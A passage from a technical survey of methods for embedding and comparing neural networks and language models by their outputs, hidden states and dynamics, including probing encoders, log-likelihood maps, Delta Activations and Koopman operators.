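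Some probing encoders used the same inputs for every network, while others chose each input after seeing the previous output. This second, adaptive strategy can help identify a network's language. For example, the prober can supply four a's and then b's until the network predicts a c. The number of b's gives the first offset, and continuing in the same way through the c's and d's gives the other two. Once a fixed string has the wrong number of b's, it no longer belongs to the network's language, and later outputs may mean little. With six possible offsets for b and six for c, covering every combination takes 36 fixed strings but only one adaptive string. Herrmann and colleagues prove that adaptive probing can need exponentially fewer inputs for some sets of functions, though not for all.

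The table shows how far the emulator's outputs were from those of the original networks, so lower numbers are better.

| What the encoder used | Artificial languages | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics of the weights | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| All weights in one list | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| A transformer that reads the weights unit by unit | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| A weight reader that ignores the order of units | 0.046 | 0.024 |
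| Fixed probes | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Adaptive probes | 0.015 | 0.017 |

On the languages, adaptive probing reduced the loss to about a third of the best weight reader's, and only its emulator performed about as well as the original networks. Fixed probes did just as well as adaptive ones on digits, and adaptive probing was sometimes unstable in training. The weight reader that ignores the order of units was the most consistent method for predicting a network's accuracy on digits, its stage of training and the gap between its training and test performance.

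Probing gives a better description of the function. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a probing encoder cannot distinguish two networks with the same outputs, even if they use different algorithms. An encoder that reads weights could in principle distinguish them, but the emulator's loss does not reward this because it compares only outputs. DYNAMO's hidden-state loss at least rewards representing internal differences.

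### Obstacles to imitating language models

Most modern language models are transformers, which process a whole stretch of text through a stack of layers. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predict the next one. Different models split the same text differently, so at the same step they are soon at different points in the text. DYNAMO therefore can't compare them, just as it can't compare a character-level network with a word-level one.

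Researchers also have to decide what counts as time. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes layers, training steps and generated tokens as three candidates. *Chaos in reason* (2026) similarly distinguishes following the newest token's hidden state at one layer as the text grows from following a single token through the layers.

A language model applies the same weights for each new token, as a recurrent network does at each time step. But Farid notes that the full state is the entire text so far, so it gets longer with every token and never returns to an earlier value. A repetitive text can look like a closed loop only if we ignore all but the last few tokens. From layer to layer, the state stays the same size, but there are only about 6 to 100 steps, each with different weights. The earlier methods for finding fixed points assume a fixed update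 rule on a fixed space of states, and neither tokens nor layers provide this when treated as time steps.

Models also differ in their number of layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports training transformers of several depths on the same synthetic data. The similarity between layers followed much the same pattern in each model, but the pattern stretched over more layers in deeper models. Comparing the tenth layers of two models of different depths may therefore compare different stages of the same computation. Matching layers by relative depth would help if the pattern stretched evenly, but it may not.

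The last obstacle is size. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each token's hidden state, a linear state map from a meta-model of the same width needs 16.8 million numbers per layer, or about 537 million if every layer has its own map. Storing the hidden states for 10,000 short texts of about 250 tokens each would take around 650 gigabytes. The meta-model would also have to be a capable language model.

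### Maps built from text probabilities

Oyama and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, avoid these obstacles by ignoring hidden states. They give every model the same N texts and represent it by a vector of the log-probabilities it assigns to each text. Since each entry refers to a whole text, models can be compared even if they split the text into different tokens.

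Before measuring distances, they subtract each model's average from its entries. Suppose model P's entries for two texts are −100 and −200, and model Q's are −104 and −196. After subtraction, P has 50 and −50, and Q has 46 and −46. The squared distance between them is 4² + 4² = 32, and dividing by 2N, which is 4 for two texts, gives 8. If both models fit the texts well, this number approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Because of the subtraction, distances on the map don't reflect a uniform difference in how well two models predict the texts. For example, a model with entries of −110 and −210 would be at distance zero from P, although it assigns both texts a much lower probability.

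Oyama and colleagues applied the method to 1,018 models, using 10,000 extracts from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The extracts averaged 972 bytes, and dividing the divergence by this length makes it comparable across studies. Processing a model with 7 billion parameters took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of models, as with DYNAMO, but adding a model requires no training.

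In a two-dimensional plot, models from the same family, such as Llama 2, Mistral or Gemma, tended to cluster together. The plot also used each model's average log-probability, so it did reflect overall fit. Models specialised for programming formed a fairly compact region, even though they came from different companies. The nearest neighbours of Google's CodeGemma, for example, were programming models from other developers, although even the closest was about 2.5 bits per byte away. By comparison, the nearest neighbour of Llama 3 8B was almost exactly at distance zero.

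The vectors also predicted a model's average score on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and actual scores. Oyama and colleagues warn that close relatives of a test model may have been in the training set, which would make prediction easier. The choice of texts matters too, because models trained on the Pile assign its extracts unusually high probabilities.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured how far different changes move a model on such a map.

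| Models compared | Typical distance (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| The same small model trained from different random seeds | 0.1 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Two models of the same family | 0.95 |
| Two models from the whole collection | 2.2 |

Rounding a model's weights should leave its method largely intact, yet it typically moved the model about four times as far as the distance between models trained from different seeds. The seed comparison used one small model and the rounding comparison used 50 others, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that the distance between models' outputs is a poor measure of how much their methods differ. Rounding moved models of the same family in nearly the same direction, so correcting for that shared shift might bring the rounded models back towards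 their originals.

The same work compares how quickly weights and outputs change late in training. Over an interval 16 times as long, the squared distance in weights grew roughly 16-fold, while the squared distance in outputs typically grew only about 1.7-fold. Kishino and colleagues suggest that many different weight settings, including reorderings of the same units, give the same outputs.

Other maps use different kinds of output. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) extends the method to answers conditioned on particular prompts. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds a family tree of 305 models from short vectors that describe their behaviour. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the vector describes which single token a model tends to output. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance, but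 dividing the models into 19 clusters produced groups that hardly matched the families. A map can therefore identify close relatives reliably without having meaningful large clusters.

### Using the hidden states of language models

In *Delta Activations*, Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) embed language models by their hidden states. Their main method, for models fine-tuned from the same base model, gives the base model and a fine-tuned version five generic prompts. For each prompt, they take the last token's hidden state in the final layer of both models and subtract the base model's from the fine-tuned model's. The embedding is this difference averaged over the prompts. This method needs no state map, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and so largely keeps its coordinates. For models with different base models, they propose replacing the hidden states with features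 that don't depend on a particular model's coordinates.

They fine-tuned 15 versions of each of three base models, with three versions for each of five subjects, such as mathematics and medicine. The embeddings had an average silhouette score of 0.61, where 1 is the best possible. Vectors made from the models' written outputs scored 0.09, and vectors made from the changed weights scored −0.04. However, the three versions for each subject learned from different parts of a single dataset, so the groups could reflect that dataset's format as much as its subject. Training the three versions on different datasets would separate the effect of subject from that of format.

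| System | What it takes in | What the vector helps reproduce | Does the vector give a runnable model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNAMO | Hidden states and outputs | Both | Yes, through the meta-model |
| Vermani and colleagues | Brain recordings | Neural activity | Yes, it forecasts activity |
| Jamkhandi and colleagues | Brain recordings | Neural activity | Yes, but without task inputs |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Weights or answers to probes | Outputs | Yes, through the emulator |
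| Oyama and colleagues | Probabilities of fixed texts | Nothing | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Final-layer hidden states | Nothing | No |

Delta Activations compare single snapshots of the hidden state, so they don't show how it reached its final value. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (Lange and Kwok, 2022) had already treated the layers of image classifiers as steps along a path. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) compares such paths in 31 language models. It finds the main directions in which the hidden states vary at each layer, then measures how far these directions turn from one layer to the next and where the path bends most sharply. Rotating a model's coordinates in the same way at every layer leaves these measurements unchanged.

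The sharpest bend came on average 56% of the way through the layers in models that read text in both directions to produce a summary vector. The average was 89% in models that produce summary vectors but were built from next-token predictors, and 78% in ordinary next-token predictors. The position of the bend distinguishes these broad types of model, but very different rules could produce a bend at the same depth. Kishino and colleagues also traced paths through 50 models by using each model's final readout to convert the hidden state at each layer into next-token probabilities. Models of the same family followed similar paths, though the readout gives noisy results in early layers.

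*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) comes closer to a comparison of dynamics. It fits a single linear operator that predicts each layer's hidden state from the previous layer's, as DSA does for successive moments. In a 36-layer model, the operator's average error was about 18%. Much of this accuracy comes from the hidden state changing little between layers. On five of the subjects tested, predicting no change gave an error of 24.5%, compared with 19.0% for the operator. The operator also failed at the first step, where the model turns token vectors into its working representation.

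The study used the operators to compare 57 academic subjects within each model. In one model, the subject whose operator was most similar to a given subject's belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, against 24% by chance. The coordinates don't need to be aligned for this comparison, because all the operators come from the same model. Comparing two models would need an alignment like DSA's, and operators that leave their input almost unchanged might then look similar whatever the models compute.

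### Equal outputs from different mechanisms

Two models could agree on every output and still use different algorithms. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Weakly equivalent systems compute the same function from inputs to outputs, while strongly equivalent systems also use the same algorithm and functional architecture. A log-likelihood map measures how close two models are to weak equivalence on a particular set of texts.

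*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an example with two noisy four-unit systems. Each unit is either +1 or −1. In the recurrent system, every unit becomes the product of the other three, and noise sometimes flips the result. In the chain, each unit copies the one before it, with occasional errors. The input is the first unit's starting value. The output is the value, two steps later, of the first unit in the recurrent system or the third unit in the chain.

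Without noise, the chain passes the input along. The recurrent system gives the same answer after two steps because the other starting values cancel. Its first unit is then the product of what the other three were after one step. The first unit's starting value appears in all three of these, while every other starting value appears in exactly two. Any value multiplied by itself is 1, so only the first unit's starting value remains. With the chosen noise levels, both systems return the input correctly after two steps 57.8% of the time, from each of the 16 starting states. Testing after one or three steps shows that the systems differ.

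Comparing outputs can also hide a shared mechanism. Two language models could add numbers by the same method but be far apart on a map made from French texts, because only one was trained on much French text.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) presents evidence that models with the same behaviour can share a compact internal mechanism. In single-layer transformers trained on sequences from a known random process, the paper's method recovered the dynamics of that process from the models' internal activity. Researchers can check this result against the known process, but they have no such check for most language models trained on ordinary text.
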